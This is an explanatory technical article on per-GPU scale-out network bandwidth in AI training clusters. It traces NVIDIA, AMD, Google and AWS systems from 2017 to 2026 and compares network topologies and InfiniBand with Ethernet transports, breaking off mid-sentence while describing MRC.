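# Scale-out network bandwidth per accelerator in AI clusters

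## How much network bandwidth does each GPU have, and where did the growth come from?

An AI cluster is a group of servers or racks whose accelerators work together on one model. Accelerators are chips built for AI arithmetic. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units) from NVIDIA, but AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips, which have to exchange data constantly. Scale-out network bandwidth per accelerator is the rate at which each chip can send data to chips in other servers or racks. That rate was 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in NVIDIA's main training system of 2020 and is 1,600 Gb/s, or 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s), in its 2026 system, an average doubling every two years.

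GPUs need a network because training divides the work among them. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each GPU uses its own share of the training examples to compute a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model based on those examples. The GPUs must then add up all their gradients before the next step can begin. This is a collective, a communication step in which many accelerators take part at once. Other arrangements divide the model itself among GPUs, by layers or within layers, and require further exchanges in the middle of a step. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes training at OpenAI and Microsoft, where up to 100,000 GPUs compute in lock-step and the slowest transfer determines how long each round of communication takes. Engineers try to overlap communication with computation, but GPUs sit idle during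 any communication that does not overlap. Sending 100 gigabytes takes four seconds at 200 Gb/s and one second at 800 Gb/s.

Each GPU connects to two networks. The scale-up network, which is NVLink in NVIDIA's systems, is much faster but joins only the 8 GPUs of a server or the 72 of a rack into one scale-up domain. The scale-out network joins those servers or racks into a cluster. It runs on either InfiniBand, a supercomputing standard whose hardware now comes almost entirely from NVIDIA, or Ethernet, which many companies make. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* adds two more networks, one mainly for storage and one for management, which are not counted here.

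A GPU reaches the scale-out network through a NIC (network interface card). A cable connects the NIC to a switch, which has dozens of ports or more and forwards each packet towards its destination. Large clusters arrange switches in tiers. The cable carries data over several parallel serial channels called lanes, and most InfiniBand ports combine four. The NICs use RDMA (remote direct memory access) to read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. RDMA is built into InfiniBand, and Ethernet supports it through RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), a 2010 standard.

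The bandwidth of a GPU is then a product of four numbers:

**bandwidth per GPU = rate per lane × lanes per port × ports per NIC × NICs per GPU**

For the 2020 system this is 50 Gb/s × 4 × 1 × 1 = 200 Gb/s. All these figures are for one direction. The links can send and receive at full speed at the same time, and some datasheets add the two directions together, which doubles the figure.

### The speed of a lane

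The InfiniBand generations HDR, NDR and XDR each doubled the lane rate of the one before. HDR has 50 Gb/s lanes, so a four-lane port carries 200 Gb/s. NDR has 100 Gb/s lanes and 400 Gb/s ports, and XDR has 200 Gb/s lanes and 800 Gb/s ports. TrendForce's *InfiniBand vs Ethernet* (2025) dates them to 2017, 2021 and 2024, though other chronologies put HDR and NDR a year later. These may not be the years in which customers could first install the hardware. In April 2024 LightCounting, a market research firm, expected XDR to reach customers only in 2025.

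HDR doubled the data rate per lane by carrying two bits in each symbol instead of one. Its predecessor, EDR, ran at about 25.8 Gb/s per lane with two signal levels, while HDR uses four levels (a scheme called PAM4) at nearly the same symbol rate. NDR and XDR kept the four levels and each doubled the symbol rate. NVIDIA's manual for its ConnectX-9 NIC lists the raw lane rates as 53.125 Gb/s for HDR, 106.25 for NDR and 212.5 for XDR. These are about 6% above the nominal rates to make room for encoding and error correction.

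Ethernet has reached the same speeds as InfiniBand with similar lanes. In TrendForce's chronology, 400 Gb/s Ethernet ports arrived in 2021 with four lanes of 100 Gb/s, as in NDR. Ethernet switches with 800 Gb/s ports arrived in 2023, earlier than XDR, but they needed eight lanes of 100 Gb/s per port. After 200 Gb/s lanes became available, an 800 Gb/s port needed only four.

Switches with 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet ports, the next step up, are on the market. Broadcom launched Tomahawk 6, a switch chip with 64 such ports, in 2025. AMD (2026) bases a cost comparison on May 2026 prices of $66,336 for a 64-port switch and $900 for a 1.6 Tb/s optical transceiver. NICs are a generation behind, and the current top models, NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 and AMD's Vulcano, each have a maximum of 800 Gb/s. InfiniBand's counterpart, GDR, is still only planned. It would have 400 Gb/s lanes and 1.6 Tb/s ports, and TrendForce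 estimates that it will arrive in 2027.

### Bandwidth per GPU, system by system

The table counts only NICs on the GPU network. Each package counts as one GPU, even if it holds two dies, as in NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin generations. The year listed is the launch year.

| System | Year | NICs on the GPU network | NICs per GPU | Gb/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX-1 (V100) | 2017 | 100 Gb/s InfiniBand | 0.5 | 50 |
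| NVIDIA DGX A100 | 2020 | ConnectX-6, 200 Gb/s | 1 | 200 |
| NVIDIA DGX H100 | 2022 | ConnectX-7, 400 Gb/s | 1 | 400 |
| NVIDIA DGX B200 | 2024 | ConnectX-7, 400 Gb/s | 1 | 400 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | ConnectX-7, 400 Gb/s, or ConnectX-8, 800 Gb/s | 1 | 400 or 800 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 200 Gb/s Ethernet | 0.5 | 100 |
| AWS Trainium2 | 2024 | 200 Gb/s Ethernet | 1 | 200 |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | ConnectX-8, 800 Gb/s | 1 | 800 |
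| AMD MI355X | 2025 | Pollara, 400 Gb/s | 1 | 400 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | ConnectX-9, 800 Gb/s | 2 | 1,600 |
| AMD Helios | 2026 | Vulcano, 800 Gb/s | up to 3 | up to 2,400 |

In the oldest of these machines, the DGX-1 V100, eight GPUs shared four 100 Gb/s NICs, according to NVIDIA's *DGX-1 V100 System Architecture Whitepaper*. Its successor, the DGX A100, had a NIC for every GPU. NVIDIA's 2020 datasheet lists eight single-port HDR adapters "for clustering", plus a separate two-port card for storage. The H100 generation kept one NIC per GPU and moved to NDR. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives 400 Gb/s for three successive AMD GPU models, the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X.

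The TPU and Trainium rows come from the two companies' own specifications. Google lists four 200 Gb/s NICs for a host with eight TPU v6e chips, and Amazon lists 3.2 Tb/s for a server with 16 Trainium2 chips. The low TPU number matters less because dedicated links outside this network connect up to 256 of the chips directly.

Including the other NICs can inflate the per-GPU figure by half. A GB200 compute tray holds four GPUs, four 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7 NICs and two BlueField-3 cards, which carry another 400 Gb/s each but belong to the storage-facing network. All the ports together provide 600 Gb/s per GPU, but only 400 Gb/s of that is for traffic between GPUs.

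### Blackwell does not always mean 800 Gb/s

Bandwidth figures for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation are the most often misquoted, because its GPUs shipped with two different NICs. The usual GB200 rack has the older one. NVIDIA's specification for the DGX GB200 lists 72 ConnectX-7 NICs at 400 Gb/s for 72 GPUs, and its reference design for clusters of these racks uses NDR InfiniBand. Microsoft Azure's GB200 machines also have 400 Gb/s per GPU. In 2024, LightCounting attributed the use of NDR to Blackwell being ready before XDR, NDR's successor.

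Some GB200 clusters have 800 Gb/s per GPU. Araujo and colleagues list two, both with four ConnectX-8 NICs per node. On one they measured about 770 Gb/s from one GPU to another, 96% of the nominal rate. On the other, OpenAI ran pretraining jobs with 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs. The bandwidth per GPU in a GB200 cluster therefore depends on the NIC.

The bandwidth per GPU is unambiguous for GB300, also called Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA's reference tray has four 800 Gb/s ConnectX-8 NICs for four GPUs, and Microsoft's *ND GB300 v6 series* lists 800 Gb/s per GPU on Azure, up from 400 Gb/s.

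A GPU connected to a ConnectX-8 doesn't always get the NIC's full 800 Gb/s. NVIDIA says that in its RTX PRO servers, two GPUs share each NIC and get 400 Gb/s each. These servers are aimed at businesses more than at large training clusters.

### Faster lanes, then more NICs

Bandwidth per GPU rose fourfold from the V100 to the A100. Lane speed went from 25 to 50 Gb/s and each GPU got its own NIC, and each change doubled the bandwidth. From the A100 to GB300, bandwidth per GPU rose fourfold again, from 200 to 800 Gb/s. On InfiniBand, this second increase came entirely from faster lanes, which went from 50 to 100 to 200 Gb/s, while each port kept four lanes and each GPU kept one NIC.

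On Ethernet the account needs a qualification. One of the two GB200 clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe runs its ConnectX-8 NICs as four ports of 200 Gb/s, and the other as eight ports of 100 Gb/s. Both come to 800 Gb/s, but the second cluster gets there with twice as many lanes at the NDR-era rate. (The operators split the NIC this way to spread its traffic over several parallel networks, or planes.)

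Vera Rubin breaks the pattern by doubling the number of NICs. Its lanes still run at 200 Gb/s and each NIC still carries 800 Gb/s, as in GB300. According to the January 2026 write-up *Vera Rubin NVL72*, a Vera Rubin rack has 144 NICs and a GB300 rack has 72, so each Vera Rubin GPU has two 800 Gb/s links. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* also gives a total of 1.6 Tb/s per GPU.

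The ConnectX-9 manual specifies 800 Gb/s per NIC. TrendForce's October 2025 roadmap wrongly gives the ConnectX-9 a 1.6 Tb/s port, and NVIDIA's product page is easy to misread the same way because it advertises "up to 1.6 Tb/s throughput per GPU". The doubling also doesn't apply to every Rubin product. NVIDIA's four-GPU Vera Rubin NVL4, a module for scientific computing, has 800 Gb/s per GPU.

AMD has gone further in the same direction, allowing up to three 800 Gb/s Vulcano NICs per GPU, for 2.4 Tb/s. Vulcano is the default NIC for Helios, AMD's rack-scale system. The 2.4 Tb/s maximum is six times the bandwidth of the MI355X, which has a single 400 Gb/s NIC, because each NIC is twice as fast and there are three times as many.

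AMD's figure is "up to" 2.4 Tb/s per GPU, but the network in its cost comparison gives each GPU 1.6 Tb/s, the same as Vera Rubin. That network serves 32,000 GPUs and includes 32,000 transceivers of 1.6 Tb/s on the NIC side, one for each GPU. The 1,000 switches nearest the GPUs have 64 ports each, and with half of those facing the GPUs, there is exactly one port per GPU. Providing 2.4 Tb/s would take 50% more capacity.

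The same comparison suggests why designers prefer faster ports to more ports. Supplying 1.6 Tb/s per GPU takes 64,000 NIC-side transceivers at $500 each with 800 Gb/s ports, or 32,000 at $900 each with 1.6 Tb/s ports. The savings are larger between the switches, where AMD counts 192,000 transceivers in the first design and 64,000 in the second. Faster lanes carry more data through the same number of parts, without the additional cables, optics and switch ports that extra NICs need.

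### The PCIe limit

A NIC can send data only as fast as it can fetch it from the GPU. In most systems the path between them is PCIe (PCI Express), the standard connection for devices inside a server. PCIe has lanes of its own, which have nothing to do with those in the network cable, and a full-width link has 16 of them, written x16. A lane runs at 16 billion transfers per second in the fourth generation of the standard, 32 billion in the fifth and 64 billion in the sixth, with one bit per transfer. An x16 link can therefore carry, before overheads:

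- Gen4: 16 × 16 = 256 Gb/s, enough for a 200 Gb/s NIC
- Gen5: 16 × 32 = 512 Gb/s, enough for a 400 Gb/s NIC
- Gen6: 16 × 64 = 1,024 Gb/s, enough for an 800 Gb/s NIC

An 800 Gb/s NIC behind a PCIe Gen5 x16 link can deliver only about 400 Gb/s. This limit was a problem for Grace Blackwell systems because the GPU and the ConnectX-8 NIC both support Gen6, but the Grace processor supports only Gen5. NVIDIA bypassed the processor by having the ConnectX-8 appear as two PCIe devices. One connects to Grace in the usual way, and the other connects directly to the GPU over a Gen6 x16 link and carries the bulk data. Software must support this arrangement, and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collectives, added support in version 2.27.

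The 770 Gb/s measured on a GB200 cluster is more than a single Gen5 x16 link can carry, so the data must have taken a wider path.

Servers whose processors support only PCIe Gen5 can match the 1,024 Gb/s of one x16 Gen6 link by using two x16 Gen5 links, though the setup is more laborious. The ConnectX-9 manual describes cards that split their 32 PCIe lanes evenly between the normal slot and an auxiliary card in a second slot.

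PCIe may also help explain why Vera Rubin uses a pair of NICs. A Gen6 x16 link has enough bandwidth for an 800 Gb/s NIC but not for a single 1.6 Tb/s NIC. This is only a plausible reason, since NVIDIA could have built a NIC with a wider connection.

### Comparing the network with NVLink

Vendors usually state network speeds in gigabits per second (Gb/s) in one direction, and NVLink speeds in gigabytes or terabytes per second with both directions added together. A byte is eight bits, so 800 Gb/s is 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s), which is the per-GPU figure Microsoft gives for an Azure network with ConnectX-8 NICs. For Blackwell-generation NVLink, NVIDIA gives 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of "bidirectional throughput" per GPU, or 900 GB/s each way. A GB300 GPU can therefore send data nine times as fast to a GPU in its own rack as to one in another rack. Dividing 1.8 TB/s by 100 GB/s gives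 18, twice the correct ratio, because the NVLink figure counts both directions and the network figure counts only one.

The ratio of 9 to 1 has been fairly stable. An H200, the later version of the H100, has 900 GB/s of NVLink counting both directions, and Microsoft's *ND H200 v5 series* gives each one a 400 Gb/s connection; that is 450 GB/s against 50, or 9 to 1 again. The GB200 with ConnectX-7 is the exception, at a true 18 to 1, since NVLink had doubled and the network had not. In Vera Rubin both doubled. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists 3.6 TB/s of NVLink per GPU, which makes 1,800 GB/s against 200. (The product page for the same rack lists 3 TB/s, and then the ratio is 7.5 to 1.)

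Vera Rubin's datasheets also give scale-out bandwidth in terabytes per second, and these figures are easy to misread because some count both directions and others only one. The June datasheet gives 28.8 TB/s for the 72-GPU rack, or 0.4 TB/s (3.2 Tb/s) per GPU, which matches two 800 Gb/s NICs only if it counts both directions. The same row gives 0.4 TB/s for the four-GPU NVL4, which must count one direction, because a note elsewhere in the datasheet puts the NVL4 at 800 Gb/s per GPU. The product page gives 32.4 TB/s for the rack, explicitly counting both directions. The extra 3.6 TB/s is exactly what 18 BlueField-4 cards at 800 Gb/s would add, one for each compute tray, so this total probably includes NICs that are not on the GPU network.

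Microsoft gives the network bandwidth of a GB200 rack as 28.8 Tb/s. A Vera Rubin rack has four times as much, 115.2 Tb/s, when both are measured in one direction. The 28.8 TB/s figure for Vera Rubin is in bytes and counts both directions, so converting it to bits without halving it would make the increase look eightfold.

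## Can a GPU use its full bandwidth to reach any other GPU?

A NIC's speed is only an upper limit, because traffic between servers passes through switches that many GPUs share. Suppose 32 GPUs can each send 800 Gb/s into a switch that has only eight 800 Gb/s links to the rest of the cluster. One GPU can reach a distant GPU at full speed while the others are idle, but if all 32 send at once, as they usually do in a collective, they get 200 Gb/s each.

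Some clusters have enough switches and cables to avoid this bottleneck. Operators of other clusters accept it in part of the network to save money, and rely on software to keep most traffic away from it.

### Fat-trees

In a fat-tree, also called a folded Clos, every switch below the top tier has as much bandwidth going up as going down. The bottom-tier switches, called leaf switches, connect to the NICs. A leaf switch with 64 ports uses 32 for NICs and 32 for uplinks, one to each of 32 switches in the second tier. Two GPUs on the same leaf exchange data through that switch alone. Data for a GPU on another leaf goes up to the second tier and back down, passing through three switches.

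If the second tier is the top one, its switches need no uplinks and each can connect to 64 leaves. The network then has room for 64 × 32 = 2,048 NICs. To grow further, the second-tier switches have to give half their ports to a third tier, which leaves each of them with links to only 32 leaves. Those 32 leaves and their 1,024 NICs form a pod. Each 64-port switch in the third tier can connect 64 pods, so the total is 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 NICs. For switches with k ports, the maximum is:

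- two tiers: k × k/2 = k²/2 NICs
- three tiers: k × (k/2)² = k³/4 NICs

Such a network has full bisection bandwidth. It has enough capacity for every GPU in one half of the cluster to send at full speed to its own partner in the other half at the same time, however the GPUs are divided into equal halves. Two transfers can still compete for one link while another is idle, unless the network spreads traffic well. If several GPUs send to the same GPU, the receiver's NIC limits their combined speed in any topology.

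Each extra tier adds one cable and two switch ports for every NIC. Going from three tiers to four requires 40% more switches and 50% more cables between switches, according to *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026).

### Splitting each NIC into planes

The largest training clusters are already too large for three tiers of 64-port switches. Araujo and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with an 800 Gb/s NIC. A 51.2 Tb/s switch has 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, so three tiers can connect at most 65,536 NICs at full bandwidth.

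The same switch can also run as 512 ports at 100 Gb/s, and an 800 Gb/s NIC can run as eight ports at 100 Gb/s. Each of the NIC's ports then connects to a separate fat-tree network, called a plane. With 512 ports per switch, a two-tier plane can connect 512²/2 = 131,072 NICs. Every NIC connects to all eight planes, so it still has 800 Gb/s in total.

The table shows the same arithmetic for several designs, all with 51.2 Tb/s switches, 800 Gb/s NICs, and full bisection bandwidth.

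| Design | Ports per switch | Tiers | Maximum NICs | Switches per 1,000 NICs | Switches on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 800 Gb/s | 64 | 2 | 2,048 | 47 | 3 |
| One network, 800 Gb/s | 64 | 3 | 65,536 | 78 | 5 |
| One network, 800 Gb/s | 64 | 4 | 2,097,152 | 109 | 7 |
| Four planes, 200 Gb/s | 256 | 2 | 32,768 | 47 | 3 |
| Eight planes, 100 Gb/s | 512 | 2 | 131,072 | 47 | 3 |

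The eight-plane network needs two-thirds as many optics and three-fifths as many switches as a three-tier network.

A multi-plane network also loses less capacity when a link fails. A leaf switch in the 800 Gb/s network has 32 uplinks, so one failure removes 3% of its upward capacity. A leaf in a 100 Gb/s plane has 256 uplinks, so one failure removes 0.4%. The difference is larger for the cable between a NIC and its leaf switch. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), losing that link used to make the whole training job fail, whereas a NIC with eight ports loses an eighth of its maximum rate and the job continues. In OpenAI's four-plane cluster, however, a single optical transceiver carries all four of a NIC's links, so the GPU loses all four if the transceiver fails.

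Multi-plane networks are already used for frontier training. OpenAI runs MRC, the protocol that spreads its traffic over the planes, on all its largest GB200 supercomputers, including those in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater sites. OpenAI has run a job with 75,000 GPUs on the four-plane cluster, but the table shows that four planes and two tiers have room for only 32,768 NICs. The cluster must therefore use some further method, perhaps a separate set of planes for each of the four NICs in a node.

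Araujo and colleagues measured 770 Gb/s on their eight-plane cluster whether or not the traffic crossed the second tier, though crossing it added about 1.5 microseconds of delay. They tested only one pair of machines, so the result doesn't show whether every GPU can reach that speed at once.

### What the switches and optics cost

Wang, Lei and Dong (2026) estimate in *Multi-Plane HyperX* that connecting about 65,000 NICs of 1.6 Tb/s each with 102.4 Tb/s switches would cost $10,323 per NIC in a three-tier fat-tree and $5,075 in a two-tier network with eight planes. They assume $40,000 for a switch, $1,200 for a 1.6 Tb/s transceiver and $100 for a 200 Gb/s one. Optics account for most of the cost. The three-tier network needs six transceivers per NIC, one at each end of three cables, for $7,200.

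Part of that saving comes from the assumption that slower optics are a third cheaper per bit. Eight slow transceivers together cost $800 and carry as much as one fast transceiver at $1,200. At equal prices per bit, the eight-plane network would cost about $6,700 per NIC, and the saving would be 35% instead of 51%. The three-tier figure is less sensitive to the price list. It comes to about $10,600 with AMD's May 2026 prices, which have a more expensive switch and a cheaper transceiver.

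Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RailX*, estimate that a three-tier fat-tree at 800 Gb/s per GPU adds 21.9% to the cost of a $3 million NVL72 rack. The rack's 72 GPUs need the capacity of 5.6 switches at $40,000 each, and 216 optical cables at $2,000 each including transceivers. The total is about $657,000, or $9,100 per GPU, and two-thirds of it is for cables and optics. With two tiers at the same prices, the network would add about 14%.

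### Oversubscription

A cheaper option is oversubscription, which gives a tier of switches less upward bandwidth than the endpoints below it can send. At a ratio of 4 to 1, an 800 Gb/s NIC may get only 200 Gb/s when all GPUs send across the top tier. The NIC can still use its full 800 Gb/s for traffic that stays below that tier.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on a network whose top tier was oversubscribed 7 to 1, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each rack held 16 GPUs, and 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072 GPUs with full bisection bandwidth. The top tier joined eight pods into a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. The NICs ran at 400 Gb/s, so if every GPU had sent data to another pod at once, each would have got about 57 Gb/s, close to the network bandwidth a V100 had in 2017.

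The training run used up to 16,384 GPUs, more than five pods could hold, so some traffic had to cross the top tier. Meta limited this traffic by keeping the exchanges that need the most bandwidth within a server. Data-parallel exchanges could spread furthest, because the GPUs can fetch that data in advance and so tolerate delay. The job scheduler also took account of the pods. The GPUs reached 38–43% of their peak computing speed, but without a comparison run on a full-bisection network, we can't tell from this how much the top tier slowed training.

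In its later network for more than 100,000 GPUs, described in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), Meta reduced the oversubscription ratio between pods from 7:1 to 2.8:1, evidently to give larger jobs more bandwidth. For a 400 Gb/s NIC, that would raise the worst-case bandwidth between pods from 57 to 143 Gb/s.

NVIDIA takes the opposite approach with Spectrum-X, its Ethernet design for AI clusters. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that typically have no oversubscription, so a job should run equally well wherever the scheduler puts it. This simplifies scheduling and matters most in clusters that many jobs share.

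### Rail-optimized networks

Another way to relieve the upper tiers is to send less traffic through them. In a rail-optimized network, each server's eight NICs connect to eight different leaf switches. The first GPU of every server connects to one switch, the second to another, and so on. GPUs in the same position form a rail. If each leaf switch has 32 ports facing down, eight of them serve 32 servers, or 256 GPUs.

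Suppose GPU 1 in server A has data for GPU 8 in server B, and both servers are in this group of 32. If GPU 1 used its own NIC, the data would enter the switch for rail 1, go up to a higher tier and come down through the switch for rail 8. Feng and colleagues describe the shorter route:

1. GPU 1 sends the data over NVLink to GPU 8 in its own server.
2. The NIC of that GPU 8 sends it to the leaf switch for rail 8.
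3. The switch forwards it to GPU 8 in server B.

The data passes through one network switch instead of three. The NVLink step takes little time because NVLink is much faster than the NIC. NCCL can do this forwarding automatically with its PXN feature.

Data for servers outside the group of 32 still has to go through a higher tier, but it can stay on its rail. In their three-tier networks, Khashab and colleagues keep the rails separate through the second tier and join them only in the third. They also combine rails with planes. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024), an early argument for that combination, considers a site so large that an ordinary fat-tree would need four tiers and 87,500 switches. It estimates that rails and planes together would halve the cost of the switch chips and cut the cost of the links by two-thirds.

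### Rail-only networks

If NVLink can move data between rails, the network may not need to connect them. A rail-only design drops the network links between rails, so a GPU can reach a GPU on another rail only by forwarding data through a server. *Rail-only* (2023), which proposed this design for training language models, estimated that it would cut network cost by 38–76% and power use by 37–75% compared with a full-bisection fat-tree.

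Zyphra, an AI company, built a rail-only cluster of AMD MI300X GPUs with IBM and AMD, using 400 Gb/s NICs, and trained a model on it. Each group of 30 servers shares four leaf switches, and four second-tier switches above each leaf connect the groups. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025) write in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* that the design needs fewer switches and simpler wiring but offers fewer alternative paths and less flexible routing. They expect it to be slightly slower than a full fat-tree unless the software avoids traffic between rails.

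DeepSeek found almost no difference in training speed between separate and connected rails. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a cluster with eight separate InfiniBand networks, one for each GPU position in a server. DeepSeek calls this a multi-plane network, but each NIC belongs to only one of the eight, so it is rail-only in the sense used here. DeepSeek trained the same model on 2,048 GPUs with this design and with the cluster rewired as a single network with connected rails. Training processed 272.8 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day on the separate networks and 272.5 billion on the connected one, a difference within measurement error.

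A likely reason is that NCCL forwards data over NVLink in both networks, so the links between rails carried little traffic. Eight separate two-tier networks of 64-port switches can hold 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 GPUs, and DeepSeek puts their cost at $4,390 per GPU, against $7,500 for three tiers. However, forwarding inside the server adds delay to short messages, which is a disadvantage when the model is answering users.

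### Fat-tree or torus

The direct links between Google's TPUs form a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. Each chip connects to its neighbours and passes on data meant for other chips. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson et al., 2026) compares the torus with a three-tier fat-tree. Its results are calculated, not measured, and assume 400 Gb/s links, ideal routing and no queues in the switches.

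The fat-tree does best when every chip sends different data to every other chip, as in models whose parts, called experts, sit on different GPUs. For DeepSeek-V3, McClure and colleagues calculate that this exchange takes 35 milliseconds on a fat-tree and 282 on a torus, where most data has to pass through other chips on the way. The torus is faster when every chip needs the same data from all the others. For a model with 462 billion parameters, this takes 9 milliseconds on the torus and 18 on the fat-tree. But McClure and colleagues give all links the same speed, so a chip in a three-dimensional torus, which has six links, gets six times the total bandwidth of a GPU in the fat-tree, which has one. With equal total bandwidth per chip, the torus would lose this advantage.

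Job placement also matters much more in a torus than in a fat-tree without oversubscription. In the fat-tree, moving two GPUs further apart leaves their bandwidth unchanged and adds at most 4 microseconds of delay in this model. In a three-dimensional torus, scattering a group of chips at random instead of placing them along one dimension triples the average distance between them, so an exchange in which every chip sends different data to every other needs three times as much of the network's bandwidth.

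## Does Ethernet deliver as much usable bandwidth as InfiniBand?

InfiniBand and Ethernet both offer 800 Gb/s ports and can run in a full-bisection network. GPUs get that bandwidth only if the traffic spreads evenly over the links and few packets have to be resent. Ordinary Ethernet with RoCE does poorly on both counts and can lose half its bandwidth in a collective. Newer Ethernet designs reach more than 90% of the nominal rate in tests by the companies that built them. Direct comparisons with InfiniBand are rare. In the best-known one, from 2024, Meta reported equivalent performance after tuning.

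### What InfiniBand does well

When several packets arrive at a switch for the same outgoing link, the switch holds them in a buffer. If the buffer overflows, packets are lost and the sender has to transmit them again. InfiniBand prevents this with credit-based flow control:

1. The receiving end of a link grants the sending end credits for its free buffer space.
2. The sending end transmits only while it has credits left.
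3. The receiving end forwards packets, which frees space, and returns new credits.

A full buffer therefore never causes packet loss, but it can cause delays, because a port without credits has to wait, which may also hold up packets for other destinations. InfiniBand switches reduce these delays with adaptive routing, which moves traffic away from busy links.

InfiniBand also has lower latency. TrendForce puts it below 2 microseconds, compared with about 5 for RoCE. The difference hardly matters for large transfers. Sending 100 megabytes at 800 Gb/s takes 1,000 microseconds, so an extra 3 microseconds adds 0.3%. But a 100-kilobyte message takes only 1 microsecond to send, so the extra latency is longer than the transmission itself.

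InfiniBand's most distinctive feature is SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol), which lets the switches help sum gradients. Without it, GPUs often do this in a ring. Each GPU passes partial sums to its neighbour until the totals are complete, and then the totals go round the ring. With n GPUs, each one sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradient, which is almost twice its size in a large ring. With SHARP, each GPU sends its gradient once, and a tree of switches adds the gradients together and sends back the total.

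SHARP halves the data each GPU has to send for a sum, so at the same port speed the sum could take half as long. It helps only with sums and can't shrink an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other. The papers on Spectrum-X and MRC, the two Ethernet systems with the most published evidence, describe no equivalent.

### Why ordinary RoCE loses bandwidth

An ordinary Ethernet switch chooses an uplink for each packet by computing a number, called a hash, from the addresses in the packet's header. This method is ECMP (equal-cost multi-path). All packets of one flow have the same addresses, so they take the same path and arrive in order. With thousands of small, unrelated flows, the random choices average out and traffic spreads evenly across the uplinks. AI training produces a few very large flows, so the traffic spreads unevenly.

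Suppose 32 GPUs each send one flow through a leaf switch with 32 uplinks. There is an uplink for every flow, but if each flow is assigned to an uplink at random, 36% of the uplinks get no flow on average. The busiest uplink usually has three or four flows, each running at a third or a quarter of full speed. The collective can't finish until these slow flows do.

Araujo and colleagues measured the effect on 64 AMD GPUs with 400 Gb/s NICs. In a ring sum with one RoCE connection per transfer, the GPUs generally got only half the possible throughput. Splitting each transfer over several connections, which gives the switches more flows to spread, increased throughput, but using more than eight connections added little. Splitting didn't help in an all-to-all, which already has many flows.

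RoCE uses priority flow control (PFC) to prevent packet loss, but PFC can let congestion at one GPU slow unrelated transfers. When a switch's buffer is nearly full, the switch signals its neighbour to pause a whole class of traffic, including packets bound for other destinations. The neighbour's own buffer may then fill, causing it to send a pause to the switches behind it.

Operators try to slow the senders before any pause is necessary. In DCQCN, the usual method, switches mark packets when queues grow, and the senders of marked packets reduce their rate. To test DCQCN, Araujo and colleagues had seven servers send to one server while an unrelated transfer went to an idle server in the same rack. With PFC alone, the unrelated transfer fell almost to the speed of the seven competing ones. With DCQCN and one connection per transfer, it still slowed by about 25%. With several connections per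 transfer, the average slowdown was smaller, but in some one-second intervals its speed fell from 400 to 100 Gb/s. Better settings might help, but the right ones depend on the traffic pattern, and some large operators have turned DCQCN off.

RoCE also recovers badly when a packet is lost, for example because a link fails. Doddapaneni (2026), in *Next Gen Networking Transport for Large Scale AI Training*, explains that the sender retransmits the lost packet and every packet it sent afterward, even those that arrived safely.

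### Three ways to fix Ethernet

Spectrum-X, Ultra Ethernet and MRC all use packet spraying, which sends the packets of one transfer over many paths at once. The packets arrive out of order, so each carries enough information for the receiving NIC to write it straight to the right place in memory.

**Spectrum-X** divides the work between NVIDIA's switches and NICs. Khashab and colleagues describe how it sends a packet through a network with four planes:

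1. The NIC keeps a separate estimate of congestion on each plane for every destination. It rules out planes that have failed or are too congested.
2. Among the remaining planes, it picks the one with the shortest queue in the NIC itself.
3. Each switch that has a choice of links compares their queues and sends the packet to one of the least busy, repeating the choice for every packet.

The switches have to react quickly. In a simulated switch with 256 output ports, queues stayed short when the switch used information that was 100 nanoseconds old. They were almost five times as long when the information was 1 microsecond old, and by 2.5 microseconds the switch's choice of port was no better than random.

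Spectrum-X keeps PFC, so the network almost never drops packets. When packets arrive out of order, a missing packet could be lost or late, but with so few drops it is probably late. Khashab and colleagues report seeing no "PFC storms", in which pauses spread widely, in more than two years of production use.

**Ultra Ethernet** is an open standard from the Ultra Ethernet Consortium (UEC), which nine companies, including AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, founded in mid-2023. The UEC released specification 1.0 on June 11, 2025, according to *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* (Meanor, 2025). The latest revision appears to be *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (UEC, 2026), dated January 28, 2026.

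The standard's transport protocol replaces RoCE. The sender puts a varying number in each packet, and the switches include it in their hash, so successive packets take different paths. If a packet is lost, the sender retransmits only that packet (selective retransmission). A switch with a full buffer can use packet trimming, which cuts off the packet's data and forwards the header so that the receiver can immediately request the missing data. The specification also has an optional credit system similar to InfiniBand's.

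TrendForce lists Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chip as supporting UEC 1.0. Broadcom also sells the 800 Gb/s Thor Ultra, a NIC based on the specification, and AMD advertises UEC support for its Pollara and Vulcano NICs.

**MRC** (Multipath Reliable Connection) is a protocol that OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Intel and NVIDIA developed and published in May 2026. It borrows spraying, selective retransmission and trimming from Ultra Ethernet but adds them to RoCE, so existing software needs fewer changes. A transfer works like this:

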